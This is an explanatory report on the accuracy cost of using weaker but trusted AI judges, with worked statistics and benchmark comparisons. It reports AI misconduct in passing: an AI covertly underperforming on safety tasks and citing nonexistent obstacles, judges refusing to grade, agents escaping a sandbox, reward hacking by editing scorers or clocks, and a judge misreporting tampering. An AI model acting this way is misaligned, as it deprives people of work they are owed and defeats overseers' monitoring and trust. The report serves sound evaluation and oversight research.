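# The accuracy cost of relying on weaker but trusted AI judges

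## Why choosing an AI judge sets accuracy against trust

An AI judge is an AI model that grades, ranks or reviews the output of another model, called the evaluated model. Almost every judge in current use is a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies to prompts. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the weaknesses of LLM judges, treats the judge as a function that takes one or more samples of output and some context, such as a scoring rubric or instructions for comparing two answers, and returns a score, label, ranking, preference or written rationale. The judge's parameters stay fixed while it judges, and it infers the standard to apply from the prompt.

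The most capable model available is the obvious choice for a judge, but it is usually also the newest, so its developers have had the least time to find out whether it grades honestly. They may have better reason to trust an older, weaker model, but it may also get more grades wrong. How much accuracy to give up for that trust depends partly on what the judge is used for.

### What judges do

The simplest job for an AI judge is scoring a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical setup for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The judge receives a template containing the question, the reference answer and the evaluated model's answer, and marks the model's answer correct or not. If the judge errs, the published score is wrong, and so is any comparison or release decision based on it. Changing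 the judge can also change the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones because graders, policies and datasets change over time.

Judges also supply rewards in training. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the graders as LLMs that read transcripts and produce scores, which inform the reward. A judge's errors therefore affect what the policy learns as well as how it is measured. The SimpleQA experiment used one judge, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both to score the benchmark and to train the policy, with a reward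 of 1 for an answer marked correct and 0 for anything else. The paper cautions that a less capable judge may pass answers that are wrong but very long. The policy would then learn to write long wrong answers, a form of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the task. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a closely related use, in which judges select machine-written examples for a data set.

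When the evaluated model is an agent, meaning a model that takes many steps with software tools, a judge can review its transcripts for misconduct. There is often no alternative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports one researcher's conclusion from that incident that agents generate too much activity for people to realistically monitor without more AI. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system that starts with probes on the model's internal activity, followed by a reviewer model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally human responders. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the reviewer models read the agent's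 reasoning and tool use, and the investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should step in. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face record through this system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach. That is encouraging, though detecting a known incident in a replay is easier than detecting a new one.

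### Two kinds of wrong grade

AI judges make many honest errors, which are wrong grades caused by a lack of ability, knowledge or attention, or by an unintended bias. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 LLMs rated 2,904 transcripts of coding agents on a severity scale from 1 to 10, and some consistently graded more harshly than others. Judges also become less attentive over long transcripts. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) cites a result by Martin and Roger that frontier monitors miss subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of harmless activity. Judges can also lack knowledge. *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained specifically for grading did worse on questions that were not in their training.

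Deliberate misgrading is when a judge gives a wrong grade although it could identify the right one, for some reason other than a slip or an unintended bias. This definition applies whether or not models have intentions in the human sense. It can be hard to tell from outside whether misgrading is deliberate. For example, some judges favour answers that they wrote themselves, a tendency that *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) tries to reduce by disguising authorship. A single inflated grade looks the same whether it came from an ingrained bias or from something closer to a policy of protecting the judge's own work.

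Testing is a better guide to a judge's honest mistakes than to deliberate misgrading. If a judge honestly misses 30% of the faults in a fair sample, it will miss about 30% of them in similar work later. A judge that misgrades on purpose can grade the sample perfectly and misgrade other work, so a good test score doesn't put an upper limit on the damage it could do.

A judge is trusted if its users have good reason to believe it will not misgrade on purpose, though it may make mistakes. A judge is untrusted if nobody has ruled out deliberate misgrading, though it may well be honest.

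### Why the more accurate judge is harder to trust

More capable models are generally better judges. In the self-preference experiments, bigger models were more accurate both at answering questions and at judging answers, and they were less swayed by the order in which they saw two answers. *Hacking or Just Failing?* reports that a more capable monitor was better at distinguishing agents that cheat from agents that simply fail. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested six judge configurations, from small models up to a top reasoning model, on 120 labelled episodes of agent work, and none did significantly better than a narrower check on the agent's commitments. Giving the top model the policy document that governed the task made it stricter but not more discriminating. A stronger judge will probably be more accurate, but someone still has to check its accuracy on the task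 at hand.

Trust is built on different evidence, usually the kinds that Anthropic lists in an alignment assessment: reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of the training data and an automated audit of behaviour. Some of this evidence takes time to gather, so a model released last week has a short record of use, however good its test results are. Test results also generalize poorly. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that such results are informative much beyond the specific settings of the test.

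Evidence that a model can be trusted is weaker when the model is more capable, so a developer may not be able to solve the problem just by waiting. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at spotting the inconsistencies that give a test away, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* predicts that more intelligent models will probably be better at producing responses that make them look well behaved. A weak model with a reason to misgrade would probably do it clumsily and leave traces, but a strong one might not, so a clean record is weaker evidence that the strong model is trustworthy.

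OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. However, it has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes its answers, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

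In November 2026 OpenAI reported a problem seen in ordinary work inside the company, dating back to August, before Astra's release. Mowshowitz recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when the task concerned AI safety. The misalignment monitors flagged nothing in most of those sessions. OpenAI then built a controlled test from pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Sol showed essentially no difference, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.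 OpenAI found no evidence that the gap was strategic and thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation.

Astra was writing code in that test, and nobody has shown the same effect in its grading. But reviewing transcripts for misconduct is also safety work, and a judge that quietly did less of it would be hard to distinguish from one that found nothing wrong. The investigation also found that, on a particular test, one of the graders used in Astra's reinforcement learning rated covertly reduced help more favourably than either an open refusal or full help. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour.

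Newer models do not necessarily behave worse. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argues that frontier models are becoming more aligned with each iteration. Progress has been uneven in places, though. On Anthropic's automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse overall than Opus 5. Awareness of a test also does not always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to what most people would expect. It also found that the tests were still useful for comparing models.

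"Trusted" and "untrusted" are convenient labels for two ends of a scale. A user may trust the same judge more or less depending on the task and on who checked the judge. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the model's evaluators came largely from its own family. Their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, in which case some verdicts would be stated with more confidence than the methods warrant.

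### The accuracy cost, in an example

The following example is illustrative. Its numbers come from no experiment, and their purpose is to make the later steps concrete.

A developer has two AI judges available to check 10,000 outputs from an evaluated model, 100 of which are seriously faulty. The trusted weak judge passes 30% of the faulty outputs (its miss rate) and flags 5% of the sound ones as faulty (its false-alarm rate). The untrusted strong judge, if it is honest, has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 3%.

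| | Trusted weak judge | Untrusted strong judge, if honest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught (of 100) | 70 | 90 | 20 fewer |
| Faults missed | 30 | 10 | 20 more |
| False alarms (of 9,900 sound outputs) | 495 | 297 | 198 more |
| All flags raised | 565 | 387 | 178 more |

The accuracy cost is the accuracy lost by using the trusted judge in place of the most capable judge available, on the assumption that the latter is honest. Here it is 20 more missed faults and 198 more false alarms. In general, for *N* outputs of which a share *p* is faulty, with miss rates *m* and false-alarm rates *f* for the trusted (T) and untrusted (U) judge:

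- extra missed faults = *N* × *p* × (*m*<sub>T</sub> − *m*<sub>U</sub>) = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 20
- extra false alarms = *N* × (1 − *p*) × (*f*<sub>T</sub> − *f*<sub>U</sub>) = 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 198

A single accuracy figure that combines missed faults and false alarms is very misleading when faults are rare. The weak judge grades 94.75% of the outputs correctly and the strong one 96.93%, but a judge that passed everything without reading it would score 99%. False alarms also take up people's time, because somebody has to check each flag. About one in eight of the weak judge's flags is a real fault, compared with nearly one in four of the strong judge's.

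Real judges can be lopsided in the same way. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 LLMs grade feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The judges wrongly rejected less than 4% of the correct feedback, a lower false-alarm rate than the weak judge's in the example, but they missed more than 75% of the incorrect feedback, a far higher miss rate. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which planted faults in the work of research agents, found that the best judge overall detected only 47.5% of them in the final reports. The example makes both judges look more accurate than they would be on tasks like these, so its rates should not be used for a real decision.

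### The decisions, in order

The first step is to measure both judges' accuracy on outputs with verified labels, meaning grades established independently of the judges by tests, proof or careful expert review. Agreement between judges is a poor substitute because it cannot reveal a mistake they all share. *CapTrack* (2026), a benchmark of what models forget in later training, compared candidate judges on 100 responses per benchmark and chose the small model GPT-4o-mini because its scores tracked those of much more expensive models. That check suited the choice, which was made for cost rather than trust.

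The user can then try to correct for the weak judge's errors. The verified labels used to find those errors can also help adjust the judge's scores, and in training there is some hope that a strong policy will overcome its weak judge's mistakes. If the remaining loss of accuracy is negligible, the user can choose the trusted judge without taking any further steps.

If it is not, the user has to estimate how likely the stronger judge is to misgrade on purpose, on which outputs, and how many faults would get through. The user needs that estimate to weigh against the 20 missed faults and 198 false alarms. The user can also combine the judges, by dividing the grading between them or by having the stronger model write critiques for the weaker judge to read. The user also has to estimate how the gap will change, because the evaluated models will improve, and a judge that is good enough for this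 year's outputs may be much too weak for next year's.

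## Measuring how much accuracy the weaker judge gives up

The accuracy lost by using a weaker judge varies too much between tasks for a developer to estimate it from a leaderboard. To measure it, the developer collects outputs from the evaluated model, obtains a verified label for each, has the weaker and stronger judges grade the same outputs, and compares their miss rates and false-alarm rates. A careless choice at any of these steps can make the loss look several times larger or smaller than it is.

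### Setting up the test

The outputs should come from the model that the judges will grade, not an older one, because a stronger model's mistakes tend to be harder to spot. The judges should also have the same information they will have in real use, such as a reference answer or the agent's written reasoning.

Labels should come from an automatic test or a proof when either can settle whether an output is sound, and from people otherwise. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents remember long tasks, at least two people saw the question and the reference answer and labelled each of 300 GPT-5.2 answers as correct or incorrect. A third person settled disagreements.

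METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did something similar on a larger scale. Its data set, MALT, contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. Contractors and staff reviewed 2,690 of them by hand, looking mainly for reward hacking and for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the evaluated model. METR presumed the other 8,229 were benign, but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect judge would flag the mislabeled transcripts and so appear to have a false-alarm rate of about 6%. METR therefore reported its results only on the transcripts that people had reviewed.

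Faults are often too rare to measure with a random sample. If 1% of outputs are faulty, labelling 1,000 yields about 10 faults, far too few to estimate a miss rate. The developer can add faulty outputs on purpose. This doesn't distort the miss rate, which is calculated only from faulty outputs, or the false-alarm rate, which is calculated only from sound ones, but the added faults have to resemble real ones. METR found its 103 natural examples of reward hacking through anomalous scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, so a fault that left no such trace was less likely to be included. It found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back. METR warns that the instructed examples are often obvious.

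The choice of prompt can also create a gap between judges. METR used one prompt for every judge and suspects this is why the Claude judges did rather poorly. A fairer comparison would tune a prompt for each judge on separate material, then run each judge once on the test set.

### Miss rates, false alarms and sample size

A judge's overall accuracy depends on what share of the test set is faulty. In the 10,000-output example, where 1% of outputs are faulty, the two judges' accuracy differs by only about 2 points. If half the outputs were faulty, they would score 82.5% and 93.5%, a gap of 11 points. Reporting the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately avoids this problem, because accuracy can then be calculated for whatever share of faults occurs in real use.

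If a judge gives scores, say from 0 to 10, its miss rate depends on the score that triggers a flag. Lowering that score reduces misses but adds false alarms. The usual solution is to set one of the two rates to the same value for both judges and compare the other. METR chose a false-alarm rate of 5%, which is about what it thinks its researchers could handle during an evaluation.

The results also need confidence intervals. Suppose that the test set has *n* faulty outputs, that only the weak judge misses *b* of them, and that only the strong judge misses *c* of them. Then:

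- gap in miss rates = (*b* − *c*) / *n*
- standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

If the weaker judge misses 30 of 100 faulty outputs and the stronger judge misses 10, the measured gap is 20 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 31 points if the judges' errors are independent, and from about 12 to 28 if the weaker judge misses everything the stronger one misses. With 400 faulty outputs, the same miss rates and independent errors, the interval is about 15 to 25 points. A developer who wants separate figures this precise for each type of fault and each level of difficulty needs about 400 faulty outputs in every category, which is expensive, and most published comparisons use far fewer.

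Correlation with human scores is a poor substitute for these rates, because a judge that marks every answer one point too low still correlates perfectly with human scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found 36 judges with a correlation of at least 0.80 and compared them on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. On 1,994 items, each with three human annotations, pairs of humans averaged a kappa of 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.798, and the larger 405B version reached 0.790. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also scored slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b. These differences are too small to mean much, but a smaller judge evidently loses almost no accuracy on some grading tasks.

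### Gaps on agent transcripts

In METR's original test, the best judges caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate. A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the test with two of the original judges, GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. This time, the strongest judges caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging at the same false-alarm rate.

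On these figures, a developer who trusted only the best judge of 2025 would give up as much as 13 points of detection on reward hacking, and perhaps 2 points on sandbagging. The comparison is rough because METR released only about two thirds of its transcripts, so the two teams may have used different samples. There were also only around 100 examples of reward hacking, so the 87% could easily be 80% or 92%. A stronger judge plausibly helps less with sandbagging because some of it appears only in the agent's reasoning, or nowhere in the transcript, whereas reward hacking usually shows up in the code. When METR hid the reasoning, its judges got worse at detecting sandbagging but did about as well on reward hacking.

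Some reward hacking is so blatant that the choice of judge hardly matters. In one transcript, OpenAI's o3 edited its scoring function so that its work would always pass, and every judge in the rerun flagged it. In a transcript from METR's own test, however, an agent that was supposed to speed up some code altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. The judge, o4-mini, gave this transcript a cheating score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

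Two of the most capable models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to grade the transcripts at all. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's prompt to keep the results comparable. Results should list refusals separately, because leaving them out would make a judge that refuses the most alarming cases look better than it is. A judge that won't do the task is also not really available, so it can't be the benchmark for measuring how much accuracy a weaker judge gives up.

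Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every instance, because that produces too many false alarms. Real investigations are also harder than the test. METR used AI to analyse about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in, many of them millions of tokens long, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. A test on shorter transcripts might not reveal that weakness.

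### Gaps on research agents

*Time to REFLECT* used planted faults to get labels that don't depend on anyone's overall impression. The researchers took transcripts and reports from research agents, had an LLM insert one fault in one place, and had two annotators confirm that the edited version contained the fault and the original didn't. Each judge then scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it scored the original higher. Ties counted as failures, so a success rate below 50% doesn't mean the judge did worse than a coin toss.

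The following percentages are for three pairs of related judges that read whole transcripts or reports.

| Judge | Faulty reasoning (140 pairs) | Faulty tool use (132 pairs) | Faulty report (200 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 43.2 | 32.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 | 20.5 | 27.0 |
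| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

GPT-5-mini scores 16 points lower than GPT-5.4 on tool use but no lower on reasoning. It scores 5.5 points higher on reports, though with 200 pairs that difference could be due to chance. Qwen3-32B is almost useless on transcripts but does better than the much larger Qwen model on reports. Averaging the three columns would hide these differences.

Whether a judge grades whole reports or individual passages can matter more than which judge is used. Switching from reports to passages raised Qwen3-32B's score from 39.5% to 45.5% and GPT-5.4's from 38.0% to 55.3%, so the weaker judge, Qwen3-32B, went from 1.5 points ahead to almost 10 behind. But Qwen3-32B did better grading passages than GPT-5.4 did grading whole reports. Before concluding that a trusted judge is too weak, a developer should try giving it smaller pieces. Smaller pieces won't help with every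 fault, because some, such as drifting off topic, are easier to see in the whole report.

The judges did worse when they had to pick the original from among several faulty versions, especially with transcripts. Developers who use a judge to select the best of many outputs should test it on that task, not on pairs.

### How unevenly smaller judges fall behind

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on pairs of answers in which one answer contained a single planted fault: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overstated claim, or a missing qualification. Most judges scored above 90% on most measures, so the researchers also reported results for a harder subset of 245 questions that at least one judge got wrong. The percentages below are from that subset.

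| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | 92.4 | 82.2 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| Reversed logic | 86.7 | 65.6 | 53.1 | 53.1 |
| Overclaim | 89.5 | 96.1 | 63.2 | 48.7 |
| Missing qualification | 59.2 | 70.5 | 64.1 | 62.8 |

Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models, is 9 points less accurate than Sonnet overall (80.5% against 89.7%). It is 21 points behind on reversed logic but 11 points ahead on missing qualifications. GPT-4o-mini matches GPT-4o on logic but is 28 points behind on invented facts. Someone grading legal summaries, where a missing qualification can be the worst fault, might lose nothing by choosing Haiku.

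That last inference is shaky, though, because Li and colleagues chose the 245 questions partly by looking at which ones these same judges got wrong, which is circular. They also built a set of 139 hard questions without using the judges' errors, and Haiku's advantage disappeared on that set. Haiku caught 33.3% of missing qualifications and Sonnet caught 36.7%, but this comparison used only 30 questions and had very wide confidence intervals. The broader pattern held up better, since Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini were among the three weakest judges overall on the independent set but the best two at noticing missing qualifications.

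A weaker judge can also fall further behind a stronger one when somebody tries to mislead it. JudgeBench is a benchmark of answer pairs with objectively correct labels in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Li and colleagues showed each judge 350 of these pairs in both orders, and counted a success only if the judge picked the right answer both times. Sonnet succeeded on 68.3% of pairs and Haiku on 66.4%. On JudgeBench-Pro, an adversarial version with features designed to bias the judge, Sonnet dropped by 33.8 points and Haiku by 50.8, which widened the gap from about 2 points to about 19. The wider gap is especially worrying when the judge supplies rewards in training.

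### Whether a judge has to be able to solve the task

A weak judge may make most of its mistakes on tasks that it couldn't do itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) collected human labels of whether models correctly answered questions such as how the cost, equity and consolidation methods of accounting differ. It found that a judge's performance changed significantly depending on whether the judge could answer the question itself. *JudgeBench* had already reported a correlation between how well models solve a set of problems and how well they judge answers to them.

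A judge without a reference answer often has to work out its own answer and compare the work to it. If its answer is wrong, it will tend to reject correct work and may accept work that contains the same mistake.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that the relationship between a model's solving ability and its checking accuracy depends on the difficulty of the problem. They had 15 models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then had each model check solutions from all 15. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose roughly in line with solving ability. On easy problems it levelled off, so a weak judge did about as well as a strong one. On hard problems it improved only once solving ability passed a threshold.

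Solving ability isn't enough to show how accurate a judge will be. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that LLMs are often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks, in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. This is surprising because people usually assume that checking is easier. *Beyond Solving* points out that earlier studies concentrated on models that check their own solutions, so the findings may apply less to a judge that grades another model's work.

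For some tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying them together to check them is trivial. Timing a program is also much easier than writing a fast one. A judge that can run code benefits from this directly. A reference answer has a similar effect, because the judge only has to decide whether two answers match. In AMA-Bench, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B graded GPT-5.2's answers using reference answers and agreed with the human labels 92.67% of the time. A judge can also easily recognize some misconduct, such as an agent rewriting its own scoring function, without knowing how to do the agent's task.

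A developer can find out which situation applies by having the trusted judge attempt the test tasks itself, then calculating its miss rate separately for the tasks it solved and the tasks it failed. If most of the accuracy loss comes from the tasks it failed, reference answers or automatic tests will probably help more than a slightly better judge.

### Outputs from stronger models

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a stronger model's errors are harder to detect. For each model and problem, they drew 64 solutions and sampled eight of them, half correct and half incorrect where possible, so that a strong model's higher success rate wouldn't affect the comparison. The judges rejected substantially fewer wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them, but accepted only slightly more of the correct ones. They also rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but difficulty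 had no predictable effect on how many wrong solutions they accepted.

A developer who tests the judges on last year's model will therefore probably underestimate both miss rates. The effect on the gap between them is less clear. If the stronger model's errors raise both miss rates by the same amount, the gap stays the same, and if they raise the weaker judge's rate more, it grows.

The gap can also vanish because neither judge helps much. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was no better than the small Qwen2.5-7B at filtering out strong models' wrong solutions to the easiest and hardest problems, since neither judge improved the results by much. The small judge gives up almost no accuracy in these cases, but that is no reason to rely on it. Results should include both judges' rates as well as the difference.

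The models in that experiment had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, apart from GPT-4o, and all of them are well behind the current frontier. Every problem had one objectively correct answer. The direction of the effect will probably hold for newer models and messier tasks, but the size may not. Li and colleagues' work, in which GPT-4o wrote most of the planted faults, gives some support for this. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the faults instead, they were harder for the judges to detect, by up to 40 points, even at the same rated subtlety, but the ranking of the judges stayed much the same on most measures.

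### When only the comparison matters

Many users don't need to know how many faults a model makes. They want to know whether one model makes more than another, and a weak judge can be good enough for that. If a share *p* of a model's outputs is faulty, a judge with miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f* will flag this share of them:

share flagged = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

If the judge has the same *m* and *f* for two models whose shares of faulty outputs are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the shares it flags differ by (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(1 − *m* − *f*). The judge's errors shrink the difference but don't reverse it, as long as *m* and *f* add up to less than 1. Suppose 10% of one model's outputs are faulty and 4% of another's, a difference of 6 points. The measured difference would be 3.9 points with the weak judge in the running example and 5.2 with the strong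 one.

The forgetting benchmark *CapTrack* relies on an AI judge for 14 of its 52 measures and reports each change as a percentage of the original model's score. When its developers repeated the measurement with 10 different judges, the standard deviation between judges averaged 1.1 percentage points, well below the variation in the changes they were trying to detect.

CapTrack compares each model with an earlier version of itself, so a judge's error rates are probably similar for both versions. They may differ when one model is much stronger than the other. Suppose that 12% of the stronger model's outputs and 10% of the weaker model's are faulty, and that the weak judge misses 60% of the stronger model's faults but 30% of the weaker model's. If the judge also wrongly flags 5% of each model's sound outputs, it would flag 9.2% of the stronger model's outputs and 11.5% of the weaker model's,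 and would wrongly rank the stronger model as less faulty.

### Easy questions and borrowed labels

Easy test questions make the loss of accuracy look small. On the full set of questions that Li and colleagues built, most judges scored so close to the maximum that their scores could differ only slightly. Keeping only the questions that some judge got wrong makes the differences visible again, but it favours whichever judges had less influence on the selection. It is therefore better to write hard questions without looking at the judges' results.

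Labels from a model related to one of the judges distort the gap more subtly. Suppose a test set has 100 faulty outputs and the strong judge misses 10 of them. If a close relative of the strong judge supplies the labels and misses the same 10, the test set appears to contain only 90 faults, and the strong judge appears to catch them all. If the weak judge caught 70 of the 100 faults, including 5 of the mislabelled 10, it appears to miss 25 of the 90, or 28%, and those 5 catches count as false alarms. The measured gap in miss rates is therefore 28 points instead of the true 20. A judge may also favour outputs from its own family, which is a separate problem.

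Judges don't always gain an advantage from having written the answers they judge. GPT-4o wrote most of the flawed answers in Li and colleagues' test and still finished sixth of the seven judges. Li and colleagues could check for an advantage because the correct answers came from existing question sets and each fault was planted on purpose. Checking is much harder when the only labels available come from another model.

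When two judges give yes-or-no grades, the difference between their accuracies can't exceed the share of outputs they disagree on. In AMA-Bench, Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of answers, so the smaller judge was at most 7.2 points less accurate, whatever the correct labels were. This limit applies only to overall accuracy. If 1% of outputs are faulty, two judges can disagree about every faulty output and still agree on 99% of all outputs.

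## Correcting a weak judge's scores with verified labels

A developer who only needs an overall figure, such as the share of a model's outputs that are faulty, can correct for much of a weak judge's error. The judge grades every output, the developer verifies some of them, and the verified labels show roughly how far off the judge's total is. This doesn't correct individual grades, and when faults are rare it saves far fewer labels than one might hope.

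### The corrected fault rate

If a share *p* of outputs is faulty, a judge with miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f* flags *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f* of them. Solving for *p* gives the corrected rate, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true fault rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

The subtraction removes the flags the judge would raise if no outputs were faulty, and the division corrects for the faults it misses. The formula makes sense only if the judge flags faulty outputs more often than sound ones.

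In the running example, the weak judge flags 565 of 10,000 outputs, or 5.65%. The corrected rate is (5.65 − 5) / (100 − 30 − 5) = 0.65 / 65 = 1%, which is the true rate. The strong judge flags 3.87%, and its corrected rate is 0.87 / 87, also 1%. If the developer knows both judges' error rates exactly, using the weak judge loses no accuracy on this measure.

The correction doesn't fix the individual grades. The developer knows that about 100 of the 10,000 outputs are faulty, but not which ones. Thirty of them are still among the 9,435 that the weak judge passed, and 495 sound outputs are still flagged. The estimate is good enough for a benchmark score, but it doesn't help someone who has to stop a particular faulty output or reward a particular attempt in training.

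Some other corrections do improve individual choices. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) picks the best few candidates from a judge's pairwise comparisons, using a model that accounts for the judge's bias. Correcting a cheap judge was better value than paying for a frontier one at most levels of recall (the share of the true top candidates found). But the frontier judge was worth paying for to get the last few points of recall, since it found all the top candidates for about $0.42.

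### How small errors in the assumed rates matter

When faults are rare, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the error rates assumed for the judge. The following table shows the formula's results if the developer assumes a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5% but the judge's real rates are slightly different.

| Judge's real error rates | Estimate when 1% of outputs are faulty | Estimate when 30% are faulty |
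|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 1.00% | 30.0% |
| False-alarm rate 4.5% | 0.24% | 29.5% |
| False-alarm rate 5.5% | 1.76% | 30.5% |
| Miss rate 40% | 0.85% | 25.4% |

When 1% of outputs are faulty, an error of half a point in the false-alarm rate removes three quarters of the estimate, while an error of 10 points in the miss rate has little effect. Because 99% of the outputs are sound, a small change in how often the judge flags them alters the total number of flags more than a much larger change in how often it misses faulty ones. If the real false-alarm rate were 4.3%, the estimate would be negative. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, derive the same asymmetry for a related method. At a fault rate of 1%, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate does 99 times as much damage as an equal error in the assumed miss rate.

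Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half a point, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,300 sound outputs with verified labels. A developer who could get that many could count the faults directly. With 400 sound outputs, the margin is about plus or minus 2 points, and the corrected fault rate could be anything from zero to about 4%. A stronger judge has the same problem. Its estimate of the fault rate would fall from 1% to 0.43% if its real false-alarm rate were 2.5% instead of 3%.

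### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't need the judge's error rates. It works for any machine-learning system whose predictions are easy to obtain, and the version for estimating averages is an old technique from survey sampling.

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model fails on a difficult task. The weak judge, with the same miss rate and false-alarm rate as before, grades 10,000 outputs. The developer obtains verified labels for a random sample of 1,000 of them. In this sample, 32.0% of the outputs are faulty, but the judge flagged only 25.8%, so it undercounted by 6.2 percentage points. The judge flagged 24.5% of the other 9,000 outputs. Adding 6.2 points to that figure gives an estimated failure rate of 30.7%.

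The method also gives a confidence interval. For *n* verified outputs and *N* unverified ones, the 95% interval is:

estimate ± 1.96 × √(*V*<sub>error</sub> / *n* + *V*<sub>judge</sub> / *N*)

*V*<sub>judge</sub> is the variance of the judge's grades, counting a flag as 1 and a pass as 0, and *V*<sub>error</sub> is the variance of the difference between those grades and the verified labels. The second term is small because the judge can grade many outputs cheaply. In the example, the margin is 2.4 points either way, compared with 2.9 if the developer had used only the 1,000 labels.

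The interval is valid without any assumption about why the judge makes mistakes. The judge may underrate short answers or lack accounting knowledge, and the random sample will reflect the average effect either way. But the verified and unverified outputs have to come from the same population, and the developer must not have tuned the judge on the sample.

The estimate can also be written in another way:

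estimate = fault rate in the sample + (flagged rate in the rest − flagged rate in the sample)

The judge only indicates whether the random sample was unusually good or bad. In the example, it flagged outputs more often in the sample than in the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain too many faults, so the estimate drops from 32.0% to 30.7%.

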